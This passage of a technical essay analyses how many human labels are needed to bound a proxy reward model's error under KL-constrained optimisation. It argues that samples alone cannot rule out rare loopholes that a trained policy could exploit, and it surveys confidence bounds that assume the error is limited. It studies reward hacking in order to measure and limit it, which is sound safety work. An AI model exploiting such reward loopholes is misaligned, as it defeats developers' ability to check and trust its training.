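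The limit on exploitation is less sensitive to estimation error than the MGF is, because it depends on the logarithm of the MGF divided by λ. At K = 18, underestimating the MGF by half lowers the limit at λ = 6 by only 0.12. A developer with exp(18), or 66 million, labels would find a largest error of about 5.6 and report that as the limit instead of 6.

### When the log density ratio is spread out

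Both halves of the theorem depend on ln ρ(Y) staying close to its mean. Chatterjee and Diaconis had large physical systems in mind, where ln ρ is a sum over many particles and its standard deviation grows only as √L. For a tilted distribution, they give the standard deviation as λ√Λ''(λ), if the MGF of the error's absolute value is finite somewhat beyond λ.

For standard normal error, this standard deviation is λ, or √(2K). At K = 18 it is 6 nats, so moving N by one standard deviation means multiplying or dividing it by about 400. The law is therefore accurate on a logarithmic scale but a poor guide to how many labels to collect. With 10,000 labels at K = 18, the lower half of the theorem shows only that the chance of M̂ reaching half the true MGF is at most 48%, while the real chance is about 5%. The upper half requires about 8 × 10¹⁵ labels to guarantee that M̂ is off by at most 50% on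 average. Chatterjee and Diaconis say they did not try to find the best possible constants.

In *Beyond exponential tilting*, Li, Reimann and colleagues (2026) restate the theorem for estimating the probabilities of rare events in noisy physical systems, such as an extreme wave. For the constant function, the square root in the upper half is unnecessary. Their argument uses only the density ratio, so it also applies to the MGF and lowers that last number, the requirement at K = 18, to about 1.2 × 10¹² labels. They also apply Cantelli's inequality to the two probabilities, which shows that the variance of ln ρ(Y) determines how sharp the threshold is. They note that the guaranteed error falls only as the inverse fourth root of the sample size, so halving it takes sixteen times as many labels.

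Laplace error satisfies the condition on the MGF, but its log density ratio does not concentrate. At K = 18, the standard deviation of ln ρ(Y) is 21, which is larger than its mean. About five million labels, fewer than exp(18), are enough to expect one error beyond the median of the tilted distribution, but expecting one beyond the 95th percentile takes more than 10²⁸ labels. There is therefore no single sample size at which the estimate becomes accurate for this distribution.

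The law errs in the opposite direction for the loophole that adds one undeserved point to one response in 100,000. For a budget of one nat, the law gives exp(1), or about three labels, but a developer needs about 100,000 labels to expect to see the loophole once. The worst policy within one nat uses the loophole in 12% of responses, so ln ρ(Y) is 9.4 with probability 0.12 and −0.13 otherwise, with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 3.1. Three labels give an estimated MGF of 1, which is only 12% below the true 1.13. But that gap contains all of the proxy's exploitable error, so the limit calculated from the estimate is zero.

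Chatterjee and Diaconis have a separate theorem for rare events that gives the right number. It uses the divergence of the target *conditioned on the event* from the reference. Here the conditioned target is a policy that always uses the loophole, which is 11.5 nats from the reference, and exp(11.5) is about 100,000. As Li and colleagues observe, ln ρ is constant in this case, so its variance is zero and there is a sharp threshold at a sample size of one divided by the event's probability. But to apply this theorem, a developer needs a list of the rare events to worry about.

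### KL divergences in practice

The K in these formulas is the divergence per response. Training software usually works with tokens, the word fragments a model generates one at a time. *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* (2025) states that the divergence of a whole response is the expected sum of the divergences at each token, with the earlier tokens drawn from the trained policy. *A Comedy of Estimators* (2025) describes this sum as the common way to estimate the divergence between a trained model and its reference.

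The number of labels needed therefore depends heavily on response length. Suppose a training log shows an average of 0.01 nats per token. Replies of 300 tokens then have a divergence of 3 nats per response, which requires exp(3), or about 20, labels. Reasoning traces of 5,000 tokens have 50 nats, which falls in the last row of the table. Capping each token's divergence still lets the total grow with length. *Sparse but Critical* (2026), which compares base models with versions tuned by reinforcement learning, proves a bound of this type for a policy that switches between two models. If the models differ by at most ε nats at every token where the switch is off, the response-level divergence is at most ε times the expected number of such tokens.

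The most reliable KL figures are for best-of-n sampling, and they are per response. The formula from the first section, ln n − (n−1)/n, gives 1.8 nats for n = 16, 3.6 for n = 100 and 5.9 for n = 1,000. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that this formula is only an upper bound, though many papers had treated it as exact. It is nearly exact when n is small enough that the n draws rarely include the same response twice, but it can be far too high when there are few possible answers. In their example, a model gives one of two answers with equal probability, and the true divergence never exceeds ln 2 (0.69 nats), however large n is. They find that n below 1,000 already gives very good trade-offs between win rate and divergence, so a developer who uses best-of-n will normally stay under 6 nats. With normally distributed error,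 10,000 labels are about enough for 6 nats.

The exp(K) law also works well for best-of-n. When the formula is exact, the density ratio is never more than n, so ln ρ is never more than one nat above its mean, and its standard deviation is about 1 for any large n. A modest multiple of n labelled responses is therefore enough to estimate the average error of the best-of-n policy itself. That estimate does not cover other policies with the same divergence, which can concentrate on a loophole more heavily than best-of-n can.

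According to the book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), RLHF algorithms that change the model's parameters, such as the widely used PPO, usually produce much more KL divergence than best-of-n does. Developers partly control the amount through the penalty coefficient. *KL-Regularised Q-Learning* (2025) varied this coefficient to produce policies at a range of distances from the starting model, on a summarisation task and a dialogue task, and found that PPO and a rival algorithm earned very similar rewards at the same divergence. No typical value of K carries over from one setup to another, so a developer has to take K from the run in question.

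Recent work on reinforcement learning for reasoning and other tasks mostly compares it with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates example answers. *RL's Razor* (2025) found that a model's divergence from the base model on the new task predicts how much it forgets of its other abilities, and that reinforcement learning causes less forgetting. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) also measured smaller divergences for GRPO, a reinforcement-learning algorithm, than for supervised fine-tuning, using 100 examples. These results suggest that reinforcement learning may need somewhat fewer labels than supervised fine-tuning, but they don't establish how many it needs.

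The second comparison can also mislead, because *Retaining by Doing* measures KL(P‖Q), the divergence of the initial policy from the tuned one, while the change-of-measure bound uses KL(Q‖P). The two can differ widely. A policy that raises the loophole's probability from 0.00001 to 0.74 has a KL(Q‖P) of 8 nats but a KL(P‖Q) of only 1.3. A developer who put the smaller number into the exp(K) law would collect about four labels instead of 3,000, and even 3,000 would be too few to find this loophole.

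### Why the error bars look reassuring

Someone who does not know the tail of the error cannot calculate the required sample size in advance. The natural alternative is to keep labelling until the estimated variance is small. Chatterjee and Diaconis prove that this rule is unsound. For any tolerance ε, there is a sample size, depending on ε alone, at which the estimated variance is below ε with probability at least 1 − 4ε. It is the same sample size for every pair of distributions, including pairs so far apart that the estimate is still worthless. (Their limit on that sample size is about 2 × 10³⁰³ for ε = 0.1, so the theorem is an argument of principle.)

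In practice the rule fails much sooner, because below the required sample size nearly all the density ratios in the sample are close to zero. Their squares are even closer to zero, which makes the estimated variance small too. Chatterjee and Diaconis demonstrate this with 100 tosses of a fair coin, reweighted to imitate a coin that lands heads 70% of the time. The divergence is 8.2 nats and the correct answer is exactly 1. As the sample grew from one draw to a million, the estimated standard deviation stayed fairly small throughout and did not reflect the actual error. A small estimated variance is necessary for convergence but not sufficient. Practitioners usually prefer a relative version, like the standard-error formula in the previous section. Chatterjee and Diaconis suspect that it has the same defect but have no proof.

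Where the true variance is available, basing the sample size on it errs on the side of caution. *Bayesian Update with Importance Sampling* (Sanz-Alonso and Wang, 2020) gives an exact formula for normal distributions, which implies that the mean square of the density ratio is exp(2K) for standard normal error. Keeping the relative standard error of M̂ below 1 therefore takes about exp(2K) labels, or 8.9 million at K = 8. Trustworthy error bars need even more. The boundary that Molchanov and Panov found for normally distributed estimation errors corresponds to exp(4K) labels, or 3,000 at K = 2 and 490 million at K = 5.

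Estimating such a variance is harder than estimating the MGF. For example, Sanz-Alonso's 2016 paper on importance sampling includes a table of minimum sample sizes based on the variance, which he calculated by simulation with 100 million draws. For a normal distribution shifted by 3.5, the table gives about 10,000, but the exact formula gives 173,000. The simulation probably underestimated the variance because the mean square of the density ratio depends on draws near 7, and a standard normal variable exceeds 7 about once in 800 billion draws.

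The variance can be infinite even when the KL divergence is finite. Li and colleagues construct an example with normal distributions. It also happens with Laplace error, where the variance of exp(λX) is infinite for any budget above 0.4 nats. Repeating the estimate does not reliably expose the problem. Li and colleagues ran several rare-event samplers ten times each on a small stochastic system. With one popular method, which fits a normal distribution to the rare event, the estimated relative error was small in most runs and very large in an occasional one. They attribute this to the fitted distribution's tails, which are so thin that the true variance is infinite. A developer who splits the labels into a few batches could easily see only the small error estimates.

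### A better diagnostic

Chatterjee and Diaconis propose looking at the share of the largest term instead. For the MGF, the normalising constant cancels, and the quantity is

Q_N = exp(λX_max)/(exp(λX₁) + ... + exp(λX_N)).

The average over repeated samples of the largest term's share of the sum, q_N, is always between 0 and 1. The suggested rule is to accept the estimate when q_N falls below a threshold such as 0.01. Below the required sample size, the sum is about as large as its largest term, because the sample has only just reached the edge of the region that contributes most to the expectation.

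The method performed well on a problem that prompted the work. The computer scientist Donald Knuth used importance sampling to count the paths that cross a 10 × 10 grid without meeting themselves, about 1.6 × 10²⁴ of them, and noticed huge fluctuations. For Knuth's sampling method, q_N was above 0.2 at 1,000 samples, began to get small around 10,000, and was minuscule at 100,000. q_N also detected the failure in the coin example, where the estimated standard deviation was misleading.

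In the running example, q_N is about 0.03 at λ = 2, 0.3 at λ = 4 and 0.5 at λ = 6, which ranks the three cases correctly. But the threshold of 0.01 is strict. It rejects λ = 2, where the estimate is good, and accepts only values of λ up to about 1.5, a KL budget of roughly one nat.

Sanz-Alonso suggests another measure, an effective sample size equal to N divided by the exponential of the weights' KL divergence from equal weights. If K is below ln N and only one response has the largest error, the plug-in worst case has a divergence of K by construction, so the effective sample size is N × exp(−K). With 10,000 labels, it is 1,350 at K = 2 and 3.4 at K = 8. This rule is handy, but it depends only on N and K, so it gives no information about the tail.

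Of these measures, q_N has the best theoretical support. Chatterjee and Diaconis prove in general that q_N must become small if the estimate converges, so a large value is a reliable sign that the estimate has not converged. They prove the converse, that a small q_N implies convergence, only for certain physical models, and they give a counterexample. In it, samples are drawn uniformly from a long list of items, and the target puts half its probability on one of them. Until that item turns up, all the density ratios are equal and the largest term has a share of 1/N.

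The loophole example has the same structure. In the nine samples out of ten that miss the loophole, Q_N is 0.0001, a hundredth of the threshold. Averaging over many samples would raise q_N to about 0.05 and trigger the warning, because some of the samples would include the loophole. Drawing more samples takes only computer time in Knuth's problem, but here each sample requires another 10,000 labels. A developer who collected enough of them would have found the loophole anyway.

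## Can samples alone ever rule out rare, huge errors?

Samples alone cannot rule out rare, huge errors. The estimators and diagnostics in the last two sections all missed a loophole that was absent from the sample, and any other method would too unless the developer assumes something about the errors in advance.

The developer wants a number U, calculated from the N labelled errors, that is at least Λ(λ) with 95% confidence. If the 95% holds for every error distribution, U is a *distribution-free* upper confidence bound. Such bounds exist but are useless, because they must be infinite at least 95% of the time, even when the error is normally distributed.

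### A normal distribution with a rare addition

Suppose the error is standard normal, except that one response in 100,000 has an error of 1,000. These errors are as rare as the loophole in the earlier sections, so about 90% of samples of 10,000 responses contain none. No test can distinguish such a sample from one drawn from the original running example, because all its errors are ordinary normal errors.

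For normal error alone, Λ(1) is 0.5. With the addition,

Λ(1) = ln(0.99999 × exp(0.5) + 0.00001 × exp(1,000)) ≈ 1,000 − ln(100,000) ≈ 988.

The plug-in estimate is about 0.5 if the sample misses the large error and 991 if the sample contains it once. Almost no sample of this size gives an estimate in between.

The limit on exploitation changes just as much. For normal error, a policy within one nat of the reference has a mean error of at most 1.4. With the addition, such a policy can produce the large error with a frequency of just under 0.12, as with the loophole, which raises the limit on mean error to about 118. At eight nats, the limit is about 740 instead of 4. The addition raises the mean error under the reference by only 0.01.

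Making the large error rarer makes it harder to detect but not much less exploitable. If it occurs in one response in a million, a sample of 10,000 misses it 99% of the time, and a one-nat policy can still reach a mean error of about 95. Increasing the error's size from a thousand to a million makes the achievable mean error a thousand times higher without changing how often the sample misses it.

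### The proof

Let U be a distribution-free upper confidence bound on Λ(λ) with confidence 1 − α, and let P be the true distribution of the error. For any number B, however large, and any small probability ε, let P' be the contaminated distribution in which the error is drawn from P with probability 1 − ε and equals t with probability ε, where t > (B + ln(1/ε))/λ.

1. The MGF of P' is at least ε × exp(λt), so its logarithm is at least λt − ln(1/ε), which is more than B.
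2. U has to be valid for P' as well. If the errors come from P', U therefore exceeds B with probability at least 1 − α.
3. All N errors in a sample from P' come from P with probability (1 − ε)^N, which is at least 1 − Nε. The probability of any event that depends on the sample therefore differs by at most Nε between P and P'.
4. So if the errors come from P, U exceeds B with probability at least 1 − α − Nε.

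Since ε was arbitrary and U does not depend on it, letting ε shrink to zero shows that U exceeds B with probability at least 1 − α. B was also arbitrary, so U is infinite with probability at least 1 − α.

A developer could do equally well without any labels by reporting infinity with probability 95% and zero otherwise. The same argument applies to a test that certifies proxies as safe. If the test has at most a 5% chance of certifying a proxy whose Λ(λ) is above some threshold, then it also has at most a 5% chance of certifying a proxy with no error at all.

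Knowing that the MGF is finite does not help, because if P is light-tailed, so is P'. Knowing only that P is sub-Gaussian or bounded is also not enough, because adding a single point leaves a sub-Gaussian distribution sub-Gaussian with a larger σ, and a bounded one bounded with a larger maximum. The developer has to know a value for σ or for the maximum. Avoiding Λ does not help either. A policy with any positive budget can raise the frequency of the error t from ε to some fixed fraction. Its mean error then grows in proportion to t, so the limit on exploitation also has no finite distribution-free upper bound.

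### The same problem for an ordinary mean

With a budget of zero, the only permitted policy is the reference, and the limit on exploitation is the mean error under that policy. Even this mean has no useful distribution-free bound. *The nonexistence of certain statistical procedures in nonparametric problems* (Bahadur and Savage, 1956) proves this for any class of distributions that meets three conditions: every member has a finite mean, every real number is the mean of some member, and any mixture of two members is also a member.

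*Notes on The Nonexistence of Certain Statistical Procedures in Nonparametric Problems* (Chen, 2023) restates their results with proofs. If a confidence set contains the true mean with probability at least 95% under every distribution in the class, it also contains each other real number with probability at least 95%. For example, when the true mean error is 0, the set must include a million at least 95% of the time. The theorem also covers sampling plans with a stopping rule, so it still applies to a developer who keeps labelling until the results look satisfactory.

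Standard error bars are finite, so by this theorem they have no guaranteed coverage. *Finite Sample Nonparametric Inference and Large Sample Efficiency* (Romano and Wolf, 2000) states that if an interval is bounded with probability 1 under even one distribution, its guaranteed coverage over the whole class is zero, even if every distribution in the class has finite moments of all orders. Intervals based on the bootstrap or the normal approximation do approach their stated coverage for each fixed distribution as N grows. But the sample size they need depends on the distribution, and for any N there are distributions under which they almost always miss the true value. *Impossible Inference in Econometrics* (Bertanha and Moreira, 2016) distinguishes this failure of bounded confidence sets from the failure of tests, where the chance of a correct rejection is no higher than the permitted chance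 of a false one. Bahadur and Savage proved both for the mean.

Their theorem does not apply directly to the MGF. Its second condition requires that the mean can be any real number, but exp(λX) is never negative. An upper bound is still impossible, as the proof above shows. Chen gives exactly this case, the mean of a non-negative variable, as the objective of the notes.

A corollary by Bahadur and Savage shows that the variance of a distribution and the upper end of its range are both *uncontrollable*, meaning that no number calculated from the sample exceeds either one with a guaranteed positive probability. A developer who must assume a maximum error or a variance to make the MGF bound finite therefore cannot get a guaranteed upper limit on either from the labels.

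### Why lower bounds exist

Since exp(λX) is never negative, mixing any distribution into P with weight ε leaves the MGF at no less than 1 − ε times its original value. A change too rare to show up in the sample can raise Λ without limit, but it can lower Λ by only about ε, so valid lower bounds are possible.

Donoho (1988), in *One-Sided Inference about Functionals of a Density*, found the same asymmetry in other quantities, including the number of peaks in a density. Nobody can prove from data that a density has at most three peaks, because it could have a hundred more that are too small to detect. But a small change to the distribution cannot remove three pronounced peaks, so a statistician can be 95% confident that there are at least three. The underlying condition, summarised by Hennig (2021) in *Parameters not empirically identifiable or distinguishable, including correlation between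 Gaussian observations*, is that for any distribution and any number above the quantity's true value, some practically indistinguishable distribution has a value as close as desired to that number. The contaminated distributions in the proof show that Λ meets this condition too.

Donoho's method takes the smallest value of the quantity among all distributions plausibly close to the sample. In the running example, a standard inequality guarantees with 95% confidence that the true probability of exceeding any level is at least the sample fraction minus 0.012. The smallest MGF compatible with this comes from leaving the 122 largest errors out of the sum. The resulting lower bound on Λ(2) is typically about 1.5, and the true value is 2. Because the inequality covers every level at once, the lower bounds hold for all λ together, and the developer can put them into the change-of-measure formula.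 At K = 2, the developer can then be 95% confident that policies within two nats can reach a mean error of about 1.7, compared with the true value of 2.

That method discards the largest errors, so it would discard a single sighting of the error of 1,000. Markov's inequality makes better use of it. The plug-in estimate M̂(λ) is never negative and its mean is the true MGF, so it exceeds 20 times the true MGF at most 5% of the time. It follows that

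Λ(λ) ≥ Λ̂(λ) − ln 20

with 95% confidence, whatever the distribution. A developer who finds the error of 1,000 once in 10,000 labels can conclude that Λ(1) is at least 987.8. The true value is 988.5. The sighting also gives a direct warning about training. With 95% confidence, errors at least as large as the largest in the sample have a probability of at least 0.05/N, here one in 200,000, and a one-nat policy can raise that to 11% of its responses.

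Sharper tests are available for less extreme samples. Zhu and Duchi (2026), in *Finite-sample nonparametric mean tests*, study the mean of a non-negative variable with no upper limit and no assumption about its tail. To test whether the MGF is at most c, set xᵢ = exp(λXᵢ)/c for each label and calculate

p-value = the minimum, over t between 0 and 1, of 1/[(1 − t + tx₁) × ... × (1 − t + tx_N)].

The product is the final wealth of a gambler who starts with one dollar and stakes a fraction t of their current wealth on each label, receiving xᵢ for every dollar staked. If the MGF is at most c, no fixed t gives the gambler an advantage, so a large final wealth is evidence that the MGF is higher than c. The formula uses the best t in hindsight, which would normally invalidate a test. Wang and Zhao conjectured in 2003 that the test remains valid in this case. Zhu and Duchi proved this, and Ming,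 Shen and Wang proved it independently at about the same time.

Zhu and Duchi also find that, as N grows, no test can detect an excessive mean unless the distribution's squared Hellinger distance from every acceptable distribution is well above 1/N. This distance measures how different two distributions are, and for a rare error of probability p it is of the order of p. With 10,000 labels, therefore, no test can detect an error that occurs once in 100,000 responses, but with a million labels a test could.

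### A ceiling of ln N for every method

The third section's ceiling of ln N nats applies to reweighted samples. Theorem 3.1 of McAllester and Stratos gives a related ceiling for any method of computing a lower confidence bound on KL(Q‖P) from N samples of P, even when Q is known completely. If the bound is valid with probability at least 1 − δ for all Q and P, then for any Q and P it is at most ln N with probability at least 1 − 4δ. With 10,000 samples, a 99% lower bound is therefore at most about 9.2 nats at least 96% of the time, even if the true divergence is hundreds of nats.

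The proof mixes Q into P with weight 1/N. The mixture gives every outcome at least 1/N of its probability under Q, so Q's divergence from the mixture is at most ln N. A sample of N draws from the mixture contains none from Q with probability (1 − 1/N)^N, which is at least 1/4 and close to 0.37 for large N, and in that case it is a sample from P. A valid lower bound has to stay below ln N for the mixture, so it can rarely exceed ln N for P.

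The ln N limit on lower bounds for the divergence is weaker than the limit on Λ, because useful lower bounds do exist up to ln N. But a finite upper bound on Λ would violate it. By the Donsker-Varadhan inequality, KL(Q‖P) is at least λE_Q[X] − Λ(λ). If U were a valid upper bound on Λ(λ), then λE_Q[X] − U would be a valid lower bound on the divergence and so could rarely exceed ln N. If Q's errors are all close to t, U must therefore usually be at least about λt − ln N, and t can be arbitrarily large. This second proof shows only that a 95% upper bound on Λ is infinite at least 80% of the time, but it applies the same argument to both quantities.

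The theorem assumes that P is a black box, so a developer can still calculate a trained policy's KL divergence from the two models' probabilities. The theorem was mainly about machine learning methods that estimate how much two variables reveal about each other. *Wasserstein Dependency Measure for Representation Learning* (Ozair, Lynch and colleagues, 2019) extends the ceiling to analysts who have only samples from both distributions. It also reports that methods based on such estimates learned incomplete descriptions of images when the true value of the estimated quantity was large.

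McAllester and Stratos also found a mistake in a 2018 theorem by Belghazi and colleagues, which claimed that a modest number of samples was enough for estimates of this kind. The proof applied Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far a sample average strays from the mean based on the variable's range. It averaged exp(f) but used the range of f. For an error between 0 and 10 and λ = 1, this means using a range of 10 when the correct range is about 22,000.

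### How often, but not how large

A clean sample limits how probable unseen errors can be. If an error has probability p, the chance that none of N independent responses contains it is (1 − p)^N, which falls below 5% once p exceeds about 3/N. This *rule of three* covers even errors that nobody thought of in advance, since with 95% confidence the probability of an error larger than any in the sample is at most 3/N.

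For 10,000 labels, the limit is one response in 3,300. The table uses the binary formula from the first section to show how often an optimised policy could make an error of that frequency.

| Labels with no such error | Highest frequency under the reference (95% confidence) | Possible frequency after one nat | Possible frequency after eight nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1 in 3,300 | 18% | 99% |
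| 1 million | 1 in 330,000 | 11% | 68% |
| 100 million | 1 in 33 million | 7% | 50% |

Ten thousand times as many labels reduce the possible frequency at one nat from 18% to 7%. An error's contribution to the mean error is its frequency times its size, and the rule of three bounds only the frequency. In the contaminated example, the clean samples are the same whether the missing error is 2, 1,000 or a million.

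Even the limit on frequency assumes that the labels are independent, and a sample cannot always show that they are. Hennig proves that normal observations with the same correlation between every pair look exactly like independent ones. Such correlation arises when a single random shift affects the whole sample. If all the annotators follow a guideline that overrates a certain style, their labels share a mistake that does not appear as variation between them, so collecting more labels under the same guideline will not reveal it.

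### Errors have limits, and developers have knowledge

A common reply is that the huge errors in these proofs are unrealistic. The 2022 blog post *You can't estimate the mean* illustrates Bahadur and Savage's theorem with a value of 10^85 that occurs once in 100,000 draws, then asks whether anyone has ever measured a quantity for which any result, however big, would be acceptable. If the proxy and the ground truth both use a scale from 0 to 10, no error can exceed 10. *Empirical Bernstein and betting confidence intervals for randomized quasi-Monte Carlo* (2025) avoids the theorem by assuming a known finite range like this. Romano and Wolf construct intervals that are valid for every distribution on a known range and that, in large samples, are as short as those from the normal approximation.

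This reply is correct, but it means that the guarantee comes partly from the scale, and how much depends on the budget. On a 10-point scale, an error that 10,000 labels have missed can contribute at most 1.8 points to the mean with a budget of one nat, but up to 9.9 with eight nats, where the labels hardly improve on the scale's own limit of 10. To compute a bound, the developer also has to know the maximum error, not just that one exists. Reward models often produce unbounded scores, but a developer can impose a maximum by clipping the scores before training. A limited scale for the ground-truth ratings may give a useless answer and a dangerous one the same score of 0. The guarantee then covers errors in the ratings but not the harm from a dangerous answer, which can be greater than any difference in ratings.

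The blog post also suggests ruling out rare errors instead of large ones, by assuming that every kind of error has at least some minimum probability p. About 3/p labels are then enough to see any particular kind at least once with 95% confidence. The post adds that rare things can be quite common in practice. A language model can produce an enormous number of responses, most of them very improbable, so the assumption has to be about broad types of response, and the developer has to know that no type has a probability below p.

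The other strong reply is that prior knowledge is legitimate evidence, and requiring validity under every conceivable distribution ignores it. A developer may know how the reward model was trained and how similar models failed, and may know of no plausible cause for an error of 1,000. Those who prove impossibility theorems mostly agree. Bertanha and Moreira say they want to show practitioners that restrictions are needed, not to deny that valid inference is ever possible. McAllester and Stratos also allow that bounds designed for particular distributions may not be subject to their ceiling.

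But where the labels provide no evidence, the prior determines the conclusion. Suppose a developer initially assigns a 1% probability to the proxy having a flaw like the one in the example, which occurs once in 100,000 responses. Ten thousand clean labels are 0.905 times as likely with the flaw as without it, so that probability falls only to 0.91%. The relative odds that such a flaw has size 1,000 or one million do not change at all. Two developers who disagree about those odds can share all their labels and still calculate very different limits. Hennig argues more generally that suitable assumptions restore inference but that data cannot establish whether they hold. The labels can refute an assumption, as a single error of 1,000 would refute normality, but a clean sample is compatible with both developers' views.

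## What can be guaranteed if the error is known to be bounded or light-tailed?

A clean sample limits how often unseen errors occur but not how large they are, so the developer has to assume a limit on their size. This section considers four such assumptions: the error has only two possible values, it never exceeds a known maximum B, it is sub-Gaussian with a known σ, or the mean of exp(2λX) has a known limit. With suitable constants, each assumption implies the next, and each gives an upper limit on exploitation that holds with 95% confidence.

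### An error that is either present or absent

Suppose a response either has a flaw that adds a fixed number of undeserved points, or has no error at all. The only unknown is p, the probability of the flaw under the reference. If k of the N labelled responses have the flaw, the exact upper limit on p is the value at which a sample would contain k or fewer flawed responses only 5% of the time. This is the Clopper-Pearson limit, which equals the 95th percentile of a beta distribution with parameters k + 1 and N − k. If k is 0, it simplifies to

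p ≤ 1 − 0.05^(1/N),

which for 10,000 clean labels is the rule of three's 0.0003. The developer then solves kl(q, p) = K for q, the highest frequency a policy within the budget can reach. A larger p always permits a larger q, so the result covers all policies and all budgets with one 95% guarantee.

For p = 0.0003, q is 18% at one nat, as in the previous section, and 58% at four nats. The number of flawed responses in the sample has little effect on q. Finding ten instead of none would raise the limit on p almost sixfold, to 0.0017, but would raise q at one nat only from 18% to 24%.

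To guarantee that a one-nat policy fails at most 1% of the time, p has to satisfy 0.01 × ln(0.01/p) + 0.99 × ln(0.99) = 1, so p must be about exp(−106), or 10^−46. No sample could establish that p is this small. With 10,000 clean labels, the developer can guarantee the 1% limit only for budgets up to 0.025 nats.

Restricting the optimisation method helps far more than adding labels. Best-of-n sampling multiplies the probability of the flaw by at most n, so the same labels guarantee a failure rate of at most 1% for best-of-33, whose KL divergence can be as high as 2.5 nats.

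The limit on p also depends on the choice of confidence interval. *Sound Statistical Model Checking for Probabilities and Expected Rewards (extended version)* (Budde, Hartmanns and colleagues, 2024) compares the intervals engineers use to estimate how often a system fails from repeated simulations, and recommends Clopper-Pearson. The textbook interval based on the normal approximation falls short of its stated confidence for many values of p, and it has zero width when the sample contains no failures. The Okamoto bound is simple and valid but loose. For 10,000 clean labels, it gives an upper limit on p of 0.012, forty times the Clopper-Pearson limit, which raises the one-nat frequency from 18% to 38%.

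Budde and colleagues also warn against recalculating the Clopper-Pearson interval after every observation and stopping once it is narrow enough, because the stopping rule invalidates the guarantee. Of ten simulation tools that let users choose the precision instead of the sample size, they found only two with a valid default method.

### An error with a known maximum

Suppose the error X never exceeds a known maximum, B. Then exp(λX) lies between 0 and exp(λB), so the developer can use any confidence bound for the mean of a variable with a known range. The error needs no lower limit, because exp(λX) is never negative.

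The simplest such bound is Hoeffding's inequality, which gives

M(λ) ≤ M̂(λ) + exp(λB) × √(ln(1/α)/(2N))

with confidence 1 − α, where M is the true MGF and M̂ is the plug-in estimate. For 10,000 labels and 95% confidence, the square root is 0.012. The formula therefore treats the proxy as if 1.2% of responses had an error of B in addition to the errors in the sample. The square root falls slowly as N grows, and reducing it to 0.0003 takes 17 million labels.

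The range here is that of exp(λX), not of λX. Belghazi and colleagues confused the two in their theorem. Their paper, *MINE* (2018), estimates *mutual information*, the KL divergence between two variables' joint distribution and the distribution they would have if they were independent. The method trains a neural network f to maximize the Donsker-Varadhan lower bound. The second term of that bound is the logarithm of an average of exp(f), which has the same form as Λ̂.

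*MINE* proves that the estimate is consistent, meaning that some network can approximate the true value as closely as desired and that, for a given family of networks, the estimate from a finite sample converges as the sample grows. These results don't establish how many samples are needed. The faulty theorem was meant to show that a polynomial number is enough, but McAllester and Stratos conclude that the corrected bound depends exponentially on the largest value of f.

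Using the range of f instead of the range of exp(f) gives a sample size that is far too small, because Hoeffding's inequality requires a sample size proportional to the square of the range. Suppose f lies between 0 and 10, and we want 95% confidence that the sample average of exp(f) is no more than 1 below its true mean. The formula gives 150 samples if we use the range of f, which is 10, but 730 million if we correctly use the range of exp(f), which is about 22,000.

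Hoeffding's inequality ignores the variance of exp(λX), which is usually tiny compared with the square of its range. Maurer and Pontil (2009), in *Empirical Bernstein Bounds and Sample Variance Penalization*, prove a bound that uses the sample variance V̂:

M(λ) ≤ M̂(λ) + √(2V̂ × ln(2/α)/N) + exp(λB) × 7 ln(2/α)/(3(N − 1)).

The bound is valid even when the sample variance is far too low, because B limits how far off the sample estimate can be. Maurer and Pontil first prove that, with confidence 1 − δ, the true standard deviation exceeds the sample standard deviation by at most √(2 ln(1/δ)/(N − 1)) times the range. The last term of the bound includes this allowance. For 10,000 labels, that term is 0.00086 × exp(λB), about a fourteenth of Hoeffding's.

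### Betting that the mean is low

A better bound comes from an imaginary gambler. Waudby-Smith and Ramdas (2020), in *Estimating means of bounded random variables by betting*, develop the idea in general, and one simple bet is enough here. Let Yᵢ = exp(λ(Xᵢ − B)), which lies between 0 and 1. To test whether the mean of Y could be as high as m, the gambler starts with one dollar and bets on low values. After N labels the gambler has

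(1 + m − Y₁) × ... × (1 + m − Y_N)

dollars. If the true mean is m or higher, the bet gives no advantage, so the gambler reaches 20 dollars with a probability of at most 5%. The upper confidence limit is therefore the smallest m at which the final wealth is 20 dollars, and multiplying it by exp(λB) gives the limit on M(λ).

This bet also explains why an upper bound needs a known maximum and a lower bound does not. The gambler in the previous section bet on a high mean and could never lose more than the stake, even in the worst case, when Y was 0. A bet on a low mean loses money when Y is large. If Y is at most 1, the gambler keeps at least a fraction m of their wealth, but if Y had no maximum, a single label could leave the gambler in debt and the argument would fail.

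If every Y is close to zero, the gambler has about (1 + m)^N dollars, and m is 0.0003, the same as the exact limit for a flaw that never appeared. In the running example, the limit on M(λ) is very close to M̂(λ) + (3/N) × exp(λB) for values of λ below 1, where the plug-in estimate is reliable. Waudby-Smith and Ramdas show that the betting bound's guarantee covers all sample sizes at once, as long as each stake depends only on earlier labels, so a developer can check the limit repeatedly and keep labelling until it is satisfactory.

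Their adaptive betting strategies also gave tighter intervals than Hoeffding and empirical Bernstein in simulations. In large samples, the empirical Bernstein interval they derive by betting is about 8% narrower than Maurer and Pontil's at 95% confidence, a modest gain from treating the variance better. For an MGF, the drop from 0.00086 to 0.0003 in the term that multiplies exp(λB) matters more.

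### Bands around the whole distribution

Another approach uses the Dvoretzky-Kiefer-Wolfowitz inequality. It guarantees, with confidence 1 − α, that for every x at once the true probability of an error of at most x is no less than the sample fraction minus √(ln(1/α)/(2N)). The largest MGF consistent with this comes from moving the smallest errors in the sample to B. With 10,000 labels and 95% confidence, this means moving about 122 errors.

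Phan, Thomas and Learned-Miller (2021), in *Towards Practical Mean Bounds for Small Samples*, trace this method to Anderson in 1969 and note that at 95% confidence it is never looser than Hoeffding's inequality. Budde and colleagues recommend it for average rewards with a known maximum, and prove that it can at best halve the width of the Hoeffding interval. For an MGF the improvement is negligible, because the 122 smallest errors contribute almost nothing to M̂ and moving them to B still adds the same 1.2%.

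Anderson also proposed bands of unequal width. A band that narrows in the upper tail can reduce the 1.2% to a small multiple of 1/N, which makes the resulting bound competitive with the betting bound. Phan and colleagues have since constructed a bound that is at least as tight as Anderson's for every sample and reduces to the Clopper-Pearson limit when the variable takes only the values 0 and 1. They designed it for small samples. Computing it requires solving an optimisation problem for each of thousands of simulated samples, which they report takes a few seconds for 50 observations.

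### Choosing λ after seeing the data

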